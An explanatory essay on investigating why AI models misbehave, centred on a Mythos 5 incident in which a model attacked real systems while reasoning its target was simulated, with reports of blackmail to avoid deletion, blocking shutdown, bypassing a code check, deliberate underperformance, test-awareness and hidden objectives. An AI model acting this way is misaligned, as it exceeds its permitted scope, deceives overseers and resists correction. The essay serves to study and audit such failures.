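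The same test applies to beliefs, and Opus 4.7 comes closest to passing it. In replays of its run, the model engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed this (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. So a belief that it had permission explains its behaviour much better than a belief that the target was fake. But the model may not have held any belief about permission. It mentioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, and a model that had never considered the question would also obey a notice.

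For Mythos 5, at least four explanations are possible.

| Explanation | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | An outright statement ended the original plan | Hints made the model voice doubt but did not change its actions |
| Self-deception | It admitted possible harm less often once it had committed itself, and grew more certain when challenged | There are only weak signs that it knew better |
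| Indifference | It acted much the same whether the added signs pointed to a real internet or a fake one | The outright statement and the scope reminder both stopped it |
| Momentum | The reminder lost much of its force within three turns | Hints also failed at action 58, before the model had done any harm |

An honest mistake does not fully explain the run, and complete indifference does not fit it either. Self-deception is harder to judge because it requires a motive. The best evidence for a motive is the direction of the errors. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the person they were targeting. One was that someone who keeps instructions for an AI assistant among their files must be an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. A careless reasoner should sometimes err the other way, though a cybersecurity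 exercise would give even that reasoner some reason to expect simulations.

The research model's behaviour hints at the motive. When Anthropic changed the model's instructions to let it abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. Once it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. Giving Mythos 5 the same option would be a good test. If it then read the evidence more fairly, its drive to finish the task had probably been distorting its judgement.

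Self-deception and momentum may not be separate in a language model. The model continues a text, and if that text describes an attack in progress, a justification for the attack is a likely continuation. A person's justification would protect a motive, whereas a model's might only be consistent with the preceding text. The difference affects the repair, since frequent reminders of scope would help against momentum, while a bias in weighing evidence has to be trained out. Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in Mythos 5's training but found no single root cause. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

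### The case for model forensics

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of inquiry "model forensics". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) traces the older term "AI forensics" to Baggili and Behzadan, who used it for the forensic investigation of AI systems in general, including matters such as which model somebody used. Model forensics is the study of why a model did something. A developer that catches its model deleting safety code needs to know whether the model was confused or meant to do harm. A simple block on destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to do harm will look for a way past the block.

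The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intentions. Anthropic uses "misalignment" more broadly, applying it to biased reasoning even though it reports no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The Mythos 5 case therefore remains undecided under the essay's definition.

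The main argument for such investigations is that alarming behaviour has often turned out to have a harmless explanation, and the essay lists ten cases. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained false accusations against Anthropic, apparently because it took them for an attempt to manipulate it. Models that blocked their own shutdown while solving maths problems seem to have been unsure which instruction took priority, and stopped once researchers made this clear. In 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it, but this fell to 18% after researchers removed a line that told it to consider what the situation meant for its own goals.

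The list cannot show how often the harmless explanation is right, because the essay selected cases that have one. Some of these explanations are also not very reassuring. The explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions was an excessive drive to complete the user's task, but Anthropic's September account calls much the same tendency recklessness and counts it as misalignment. In the blackmail case, a rate of 18% is still high.

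The methods are much like Anthropic's. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs, but it never raised concerns when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane. Removing the ethical content alone cut the rate to 35%. No other single change had more than about a third of that effect, and only a combination of several changes brought the rate down to about 3%.

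Removing ethics had the largest effect, although it was not the reason the model cited most often. The model's actions also fit badly with a purely ethical motive. It disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board but in only 23% of emails to a regulator. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but after the researchers had removed several other factors, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. An investigator who tested the country alone would have ruled it out as a cause, which is the problem of backup causes from the airline example.

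The same study contains a precedent for momentum. Singh and colleagues attribute a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented for it. The other models they studied did not do this.

A later paper, *Model Incrimination*, uses six test environments. Investigators read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. Since nobody knows the true motive, they judge an explanation by whether independent experiments agree. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and commit its work, but older errors in the code blocked the commit. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions, often after writing that the errors would take a lot of work to fix. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort.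 When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task.

The researchers had more trouble establishing whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let it choose a review too narrow to reveal the shortcut, and it never used this option to protect itself. This is some evidence that Kimi did not know, but it may have suspected a test or failed to understand what the option offered. Researchers also disagree about which explanations such experiments can rule out. One commenter on *Why did my model do that?*, who had apparently worked on an earlier study of OpenAI's o3, disputed its conclusion that unclear instructions fully explained why o3 deliberately did badly on a test. The earlier study had varied more factors and found that o3 responded to the consequences of its score.

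Investigators also cannot responsibly let a model attack real systems again, so they must use simulations to test whether it thought its surroundings were real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly this time. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done better than earlier Claude models partly because it suspected a test, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people.

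## Testing a suspected cause in training

The most direct way to test whether part of a model's training caused a fault is to retrain the model without that part. If Anthropic suspected that certain training tasks had taught Mythos 5 its biased reasoning, it could leave them out, keep everything else the same, and see whether the new model still explained away evidence that its target was real. Developers rarely do this for a leading model, because one training run can occupy thousands of chips for months.

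A single retraining might not answer the question anyway. Two models trained by the same recipe still differ, because the training algorithm takes examples in random order and, in reinforcement learning, the model's own answers vary by luck. Suppose that the standard deviation between such models in the rate of some fault is s, and that removing the suspected cause lowers the rate by d. By the same standard as for Claude's 3% drop, the number of training runs needed with and without the cause is approximately

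k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

If s is 2 percentage points, the developer needs about four runs of each kind when d is 4 points and about 16 when d is 2. With one run of each, it can reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points, and only if it already knows how much such models vary. Asking each model more questions does not help, because it measures those two models more precisely without showing how different another run's result might have been.

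A developer can fork a training run by saving a copy of the model partway through and continuing from it in two different ways. This takes less compute than training two models from the start because they share the training before the split, including any effects of chance. But a fork can test only causes that act after the split.

### Anthropic's search for a source

Anthropic began by measuring biased reasoning across its models. It wrote 12 scenarios likely to provoke the bias, ran each five times, and had another model score the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic concludes that its training has gradually reduced the bias, although it had not tracked the bias closely until the incidents. The decline was not steady, since the earlier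 Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, a better score than Mythos 5's.

These scores do not explain why Mythos 5 did the most harm. Opus 4.6 had one of the highest bias scores, but it took severely harmful actions in only 21% of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, about a quarter as often as Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 may have been less able to carry out an attack, or something other than bias, such as recklessness, may have made Mythos 5 more harmful.

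Anthropic then used a model to search the records of reinforcement learning and flag episodes (single attempts at a training task) in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and violated the constraint. This happened in roughly 2 to 4% of episodes across five models and three stages of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the excuse was that the tests would not check, while in only 0.5% it was that the situation was not real.

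The behavior closest to the incident was rarer still, occurring in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, or one in 4,000. In these episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks with flaws that blocked the intended solution. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

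Both kinds of behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. The milder bias fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, and the simulation excuse fell from 0.65% to 0.14% of computer-use tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly encourage biased reasoning. Opus 5 gives another reason to doubt a simple link between using the excuse in training and behaving badly later. Late in its training, it used the excuse in 0.21% of computer-use tasks, more often than Mythos 5, yet it later behaved better.

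But a flat or falling average is weak evidence that no task rewarded the bias, because a few flawed tasks could have rewarded it while the rest of the training discouraged it. Anthropic could check this by comparing the scores of flagged and unflagged attempts at the same task, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to a reward. Anthropic's account doesn't include this comparison.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have a similar suspicion. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about the training. If the simplest version of their idea were right, the bias should grow during reinforcement learning, but Anthropic did not find that it did. The idea could still be right for an early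 stage of training or a small group of tasks.

### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. It trained the first on a few early "alignment environments", tasks designed to teach the model where to stop. In one kind, Anthropic took an ordinary task, made it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic trained the second version without these tasks and also reduced its reward for asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

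The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests. The gap was within the variation the company had seen between earlier training runs, and the scores were still comparable to those of Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the alignment tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version as Mythos 5.

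The decision resembles OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update, when the company gave more weight to users' ratings than to its testers' unease. Anthropic at least had a measurement that counted against its decision, but with one training run of each version, it could have detected only a very large difference. The gap was within the usual variation, so the test could neither distinguish the versions nor show that they were equally safe.

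Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the tasks out was a mistake, and believes it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. Comparing the two versions cannot establish this, because the second also added a penalty for asking questions, which might teach a model to assume it has permission. If Anthropic still has the first version, it could run that version through the simulated hacking exercise without further training. A large gap between the two versions' results would show that the choice of version mattered, but not which change was responsible.

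### What the fork shows

Anthropic's best evidence about training comes from an experiment in which it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment tasks. On the 12 scenarios, the mean bias score was 5.2 when the copy was made. It fell to 4.1 in the released model and to 2.8 in the copy, so the extra tasks seem to have lowered the score by a further 1.3 points.

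The strength of that result depends on how much training runs vary. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and that Anthropic ran each scenario five times, as it had when comparing its models. Two equally biased models would then differ by 1.3 or more about one time in 230. But if continuing training from the same copy in the same way also shifts each model's mean score randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability rises to about one in eight. Anthropic reports one continuation of each kind, so it has not measured this variation between runs. Later models behaved better, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but they differ from Mythos 5 in many other ways.

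If the result holds, it shows that a remedy works, but not that the lack of this remedy was the original cause. In Mackie's example of the house fire, a sprinkler in the right place would have prevented the damage, but the experts still blamed the short circuit. The bias was also already present at the split, at a higher level than in the finished model. Its original cause must have acted earlier, in pretraining, fine-tuning or the first half of reinforcement learning, so no comparison that starts from the split can reveal it.

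The missing alignment tasks may still have contributed, since a less biased Mythos 5 might not have attacked anyone. The fork only partly supports this. Anthropic measured bias in simulated scenarios. The tasks it added were also more varied than the early ones it had left out of Mythos 5, so the fork is not equivalent to the version it decided not to release.

### Better training or a suspected test

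Newer Claude models did much less harm than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and the UK institute tested them in simulations. The institute ran 100 scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted a wider range of severely harmful actions, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them.

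| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK institute) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

In September Anthropic wrote that additional alignment training might account for some of the improvement. The institute's October report gives another possible explanation, that the newer models more often recognised the scenarios as alignment tests and behaved well for that reason. These explanations could both be true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations' October reports, but by its account Anthropic suggests only that training may have contributed, and the institute says only that it cannot rule out that the models were being cautious because they suspected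 a test.

A model may behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real harm, but it may behave better if it thinks somebody is testing its alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the institute's runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

By the institute's figures, suspicion alone could explain the drop in attacks only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in almost every run. Suppose that it never attacked when it suspected a test and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. The 0.3% comes from one attack in 300 runs, so the true rate could be higher, but even a rate of 2% would require suspicion in about 97% of runs. If the model sometimes attacked even when it suspected a test, the required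 share would be higher.

Such a high rate is possible if most of the suspicion never appears in the chain of thought. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the institute asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question itself may have prompted some of that suspicion, so the 45% does not show how often suspicion influenced what Mythos 5 did.

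cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses measurements from inside newer models. Anthropic had investigators with interpretability tools look for signs that a model was treating its situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. They found strong signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.1 had suspected a test in 35% of the institute's runs and otherwise behaved like Mythos 5, it would have attacked in about 39% of them. The audits used different scenarios, so this is only a rough comparison. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made Mythos 5.2's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

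Something other than suspicion probably accounts for part of the improvement. The models' stated reasons are consistent with this. When the newer Claude models refrained from attacking, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. But a model that suspected it was being tested might also give the more principled reasons. A stronger experiment would use the same model throughout and vary its suspicion, for example by making the scenarios more realistic or by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion.

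The size of the improvement is also uncertain. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the rate fell by a factor of about 200 in the institute's test and 2.5 in Anthropic's. Opus 4.8, an older model, also had a much lower rate than Mythos 5 in both tests. Weaker skills may partly explain this, and in the institute's test Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. Still, Mythos 5's high rate may need explaining more than its successors' lower rates.

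### Causes that researchers planted

Researchers can be certain of a cause in training if they put it there themselves. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to score well instead of doing what its designer intended. The variant attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to such attacks. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the experiment does not reproduce whatever was wrong with it. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to break out of test environments more than others, but says it has not confirmed this.

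Researchers can also plant a cause to test whether investigators can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking, then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Access may well have made the difference, but even if it didn't, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with the least access.

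In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. The behaviours included flattering users and slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

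| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers whose opening words the investigator supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat and the model's continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and one of five tools for reading or altering the model's internals | About 36% on average |

The last figure is an average of Sheshadri and colleagues' results for four groups of models. For the third and fourth rows, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools in those rows were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often did not use them. It never asked for raw continuations in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

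Looking inside the model added almost nothing on average for this agent, though it helped in some cases. One tool found features related to government regulation, and the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone. At other times the agent failed to use a helpful clue. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a tool found features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

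The way the researchers had planted a behaviour affected the success rate as much as the tools did. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer investigating a real failure does not know which group their model resembles.

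Earlier results also depend on the task. In a 2025 study, investigators who could not look inside the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. In another study, by Minder and colleagues, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This method suits a developer that has just released a faulty update and still has both versions.

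These success rates don't measure the chance of finding the cause of a real incident. The agent in *AuditBench* had to find an unknown behaviour, whereas someone writing a postmortem usually knows the behaviour and is looking for the part of the training that produced it. The planted behaviours also came from brief, narrow training, so they may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop gradually.

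The experiments suggest that a model can learn a habit from few examples. For the models that learned from conversations, 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations were enough. If Mythos 5's reinforcement learning had included ten million episodes (an invented figure), the 0.025% with the simulation excuse would come to 2,500. Those episodes would have been a tiny share of the training, rather than half of it as in the experiment, so they may have had no effect, but their rarity does not rule them out as a cause.

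### Tracing an answer to its training examples

Data attribution tries to estimate which training examples led a model to give a particular answer, without retraining it for each one. The classic method for neural networks, from a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, uses influence functions. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated effect of removing one example z is

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

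Here f is the quantity the investigator wants to explain, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and L(z) is the model's error on example z. ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as each weight changes. H describes how sharply the average error curves as the weights move away from their trained values. An example has a large influence if learning from it pushes the weights in a direction that strongly affects f.

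Suppose a model has a single weight, which it learns as the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The formula estimates, without retraining, that removing the 14 would change the average by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9, to 4.1. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives 36/9 = 4.0, which is close to the estimate.

The method is much less reliable for large language models. With 70 billion weights, H would have nearly 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point of lowest error, which is rarely true of these models. Redundant examples are another problem, as backup causes were in the airline's update. If a thousand examples teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and adding up the thousand small estimates may not give the effect of removing them all.

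*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight. It also describes an attempt to change models' behaviour by altering their most influential training examples. This worked reliably only for models that process images, and in language models the effects faded with longer training. The paper's own experiments test influence estimates by deleting, emphasising or rewriting the same influential examples during fine-tuning and comparing the effects.

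*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of data attribution is explanation. In a postmortem, however, an influence score is better treated as a lead than as an explanation. An investigator could use the scores to pick out a few thousand suspicious examples, then fork the training run, continuing one copy without those examples and another without the same number of random ones. If the fault became rarer in the first copy than in the second, that would be experimental evidence that the suspicious examples contributed to it. Software for picking out the examples is improving, and at least one new library, *dattri-LLM* (2026), is meant for models of this size.

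Reinforcement learning makes the search harder because the model writes its own answers as it trains. Deleting one bad answer from the record would not stop the model from producing a similar one on its next attempt. For a case like Mythos 5, an investigator would probably have to remove whole tasks or change how they are scored, and then pay to rerun the training from that point.

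## Whether a cause can be established without knowing the mechanism

Retraining a model without a suspected task can show that the task made a difference, but not what it changed inside the model. A sceptic can use this gap to question almost every explanation that developers have published for a fault in a model's weights:

1. To establish that one thing caused another, an investigator needs evidence that it made a difference and evidence of the mechanism by which it did so.
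2. For faults in the weights of today's models, evidence of the mechanism is mostly missing.
3. The root causes that developers have published for such faults are therefore hypotheses at best.

The argument applies to explanations of flattery, goblins and biased reasoning, but not to faults in ordinary software, such as Claude Code's deletion bug, because engineers could read every step of that software.

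The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires two kinds of evidence. One shows that the supposed cause and effect are suitably correlated, and the other shows that some underlying mechanism can account for the correlation. Each kind makes up for a weakness in the other. Two events may be correlated only because they share a cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do, and a drug with a well-understood mechanism may still do nothing for patients.

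Requiring evidence of "some underlying mechanism" is not enough to support the sceptic's argument. It means requiring a reason to think that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of what it is. A good experiment provides such a reason, because if luck and other causes cannot explain the result, something must connect the cause to the effect. On this weaker reading, Anthropic's ablation of the word limits in Claude Code provides both evidence of an effect and evidence that a mechanism exists. If the sceptic instead requires the details of the mechanism, that evidence is missing, but medicine offers many examples of causes that were established without it.

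### Causes that doctors found before their mechanisms

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a maternity hospital in Vienna, made his colleagues wash their hands in a chlorine solution after dissecting corpses. Deaths among mothers in his clinic fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. He blamed particles from the corpses, since nobody yet knew that bacteria caused the disease. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because they couldn't see how it could be true. The doctors who waited were wrong, so a defender of Russo and Williamson could not use their demand for a mechanism to show that the cause was not established until later.

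In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that a biologically plausible explanation is helpful but that "we cannot demand" one, because what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day. He gave the example of a prize-winning 19th-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a passenger on an emigrant ship to blame vermin for his typhus. Lice do carry typhus. For prevention, Hill thought the decisive question was whether changing the suspected factor would change how often the harm occurs.

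Hill's most useful case for anyone investigating an AI model is a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with less than one expected. All the extra deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery had made certain changes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who started work after that year developed cancer of the nose. When Hill spoke, nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he had no doubt that the work had caused the cancers.

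Smoking was a harder case, because smokers differ from other people in many ways. Hill relied partly on the size of the effect. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors and 2.27 per 1,000 doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, a ratio of 32 to 1. If smoking were harmless and a hidden factor explained the whole difference, that factor would have to be at least 32 times as common among the heavy smokers as among non-smokers. Hill thought a factor so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect.

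By the same reasoning, users' interest in fantasy games could hardly explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins 78 times as often under its Nerdy personality. But even a ratio this large cannot rule out another cause that was present in every Nerdy conversation and no others, such as the Nerdy system prompt.

Randomised trials deal with hidden factors more directly. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. Doctors can learn that a drug works this way without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. An engineer testing a line in a prompt has an advantage over a doctor, who can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time. She can run the same model on the same conversation thousands of times, with and without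 the line.

*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes two attitudes among epidemiologists. Under the "mechanistic stance", they may infer a cause only when they have identified the mechanism. Under the "black box stance", they may infer causes without worrying about mechanisms. The chapter rejects the mechanistic stance as bad methodology, and the medical cases support this conclusion.

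The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer does not justify equal trust in a company's postmortem. By 1964, 36 separate studies had linked the two, and Hill gave particular weight to similar results from different methods. The published cause of a model's fault usually comes from one investigation by the company that made the model. The GPT-4o postmortem is weak mainly because OpenAI did not show that any single training change made a difference, and there were ways to test that without knowing the mechanism.

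### What the training process explains

Developers know a good deal about how training works, so the sceptic's claim that the mechanism is missing is also too strong. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the water, light and trellis but does not design the exact shape. He adds that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes and human evolution. A biologist can explain why bacteria become resistant to a drug without tracing every chemical reaction in the cell.

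In the goblin case, the training algorithm used the reward scores to change the weights, and the new weights changed the answers. OpenAI measured the scores, counted the goblins in the answers and knows that the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Only the change in the weights is unknown. If the reward favoured goblins, this is enough to explain why they became more common under the Nerdy prompt, since the algorithm would make them more likely however the weights store the habit.

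Knowing the training algorithm is not enough to explain why mentions of goblins spread to other prompts. The spread depends on the model's inner workings, which nobody can read, and in experiments by Zhao and colleagues the habit sometimes spread and sometimes did not. Similarly, Anthropic knows the algorithm that trained Mythos 5 but could not tell which tasks, if any, had taught the model to reason with a bias.

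Investigators can sometimes find the stage of training responsible for a failure without knowing either the exact cause or the internal mechanism. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied Google's open model Gemma, which wrote despairing messages when users kept rejecting its answers. They gave several models the same neutral openings to continue. Strong frustration appeared in 6% of Gemma's continuations, 2% of those from the version that had only been pretrained, and none of those from the finished versions of Qwen and OLMo. This points to Gemma's later training, but Soligo and colleagues had no access to its details and could not say which part was responsible.

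### Whether a repair will hold

The sceptic's better reply is that even if an experiment shows that a change caused a fault, it shows this only for the prompts, users and model tested. Without knowing the mechanism, a developer may not know whether a repair will work elsewhere. Similarly, new workers at the Welsh refinery were safe after the 1923 changes, but the owner of another refinery could not tell which changes to copy.

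Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tends to approve of whatever a customer has already done. When customers say they have taken a double dose of a painkiller, it tells 30% of them that this was fine. The developer trains it on conversations in which it corrects such customers, then tests it on 3,000 new questions about painkillers. It approves none of the double doses. If the true approval rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no approvals would be less than 5%.

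A model could pass this test because it no longer tends to approve what customers have done, or because it still does but has learned an exception for painkillers.

| Customer's question | Bad approvals before the repair | After the repair, if the habit is gone | After the repair, if the model learned an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dose of a painkiller | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Double dose of a sleeping pill | 30% | 0% | 30% |
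| Contact lenses worn for a month | 30% | 0% | 30% |

More questions about painkillers will never distinguish the two models, but a random sample of the pharmacy's real conversations might, even if nobody knows the mechanism. If a fifth of the customers who describe a mistake ask about something other than painkillers, the model with the exception gives bad approval to 6% of all customers who describe a mistake. A sample of 50 conversations with these customers would include at least one bad approval about 95% of the time. But if the pharmacy begins to sell medicines for pets next year, nobody can learn from a sample of this year's conversations how the chatbot will answer questions about them. An engineer who could see that the repair had only blocked the habit for painkillers would know to expect bad approvals in those conversations too.

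Real models can behave like the one with the exception. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested repairs for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to the standard questions, so the harmless recipes seemed to have prevented wider misalignment. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

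They also trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. After the repair, it seemed almost normal on ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as computer code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though only 0.41% of the time. The repair removed most of the problem, and the developer of a minor product might reasonably accept what was left.

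Another of their experiments bears on xAI's explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious assistant. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model less likely to misbehave under other prompts, because the system prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour. Afterwards, the model still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, such as one that called it direct and honest. It behaved especially badly under a prompt containing two of the instructions xAI had blamed, which were to not be afraid to offend people and to reflect the tone of a post. GPT-4.1 without this training did not misbehave under the same prompt.

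So the effect of those instructions can depend on what a model has already learned, which counts against xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model. This does not show that Grok had such a hidden fault, because Dubiński and colleagues used general questions, not hostile threads on X, and they describe their experiments as small and artificial.

They found all these hidden faults without looking inside a model. They knew which cues to try because they knew what the bad training examples contained. Knowing the cause in training can therefore help predict where a repair will fail, even when the mechanism is unknown. A developer who doesn't know which examples caused the fault can't use them to choose which cues to test.

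### The case for looking inside

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its answers. Amodei argues that developers need it because some risks are hard to detect from a model's behaviour. For example, a model that deceives people may also deceive its testers. He wants developers to have something like a medical scan for models, which they would use to find problems and then to check whether their fixes had worked.

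Researchers have made some progress towards this. They can find "features", patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as hesitation, and can sometimes trace how one feature activates another. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to produce "Austin". A trace like this for a harmful answer would give investigators something close to finding the faulty line of code in an ordinary outage. In the pharmacy example, it could show whether the habit was gone.

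The main difficulty is scale. By 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. He expected a reliable way to scan models within five to ten years, while Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even if the company meets that goal, explaining where a problem came from is harder than detecting it.

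### What interpretability has added so far

By late 2026, interpretability had helped with only a few investigations of real failures. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) notes that such analyses of realistic failures "remain scarce". *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the open model family Apertus, states that the developers do not claim to understand their models' internal behaviour, and that their benchmarks measure how often failures occur but not why. The developers have published copies of the models from partway through training, so that other researchers can look for the point at which an unsafe behaviour forms.

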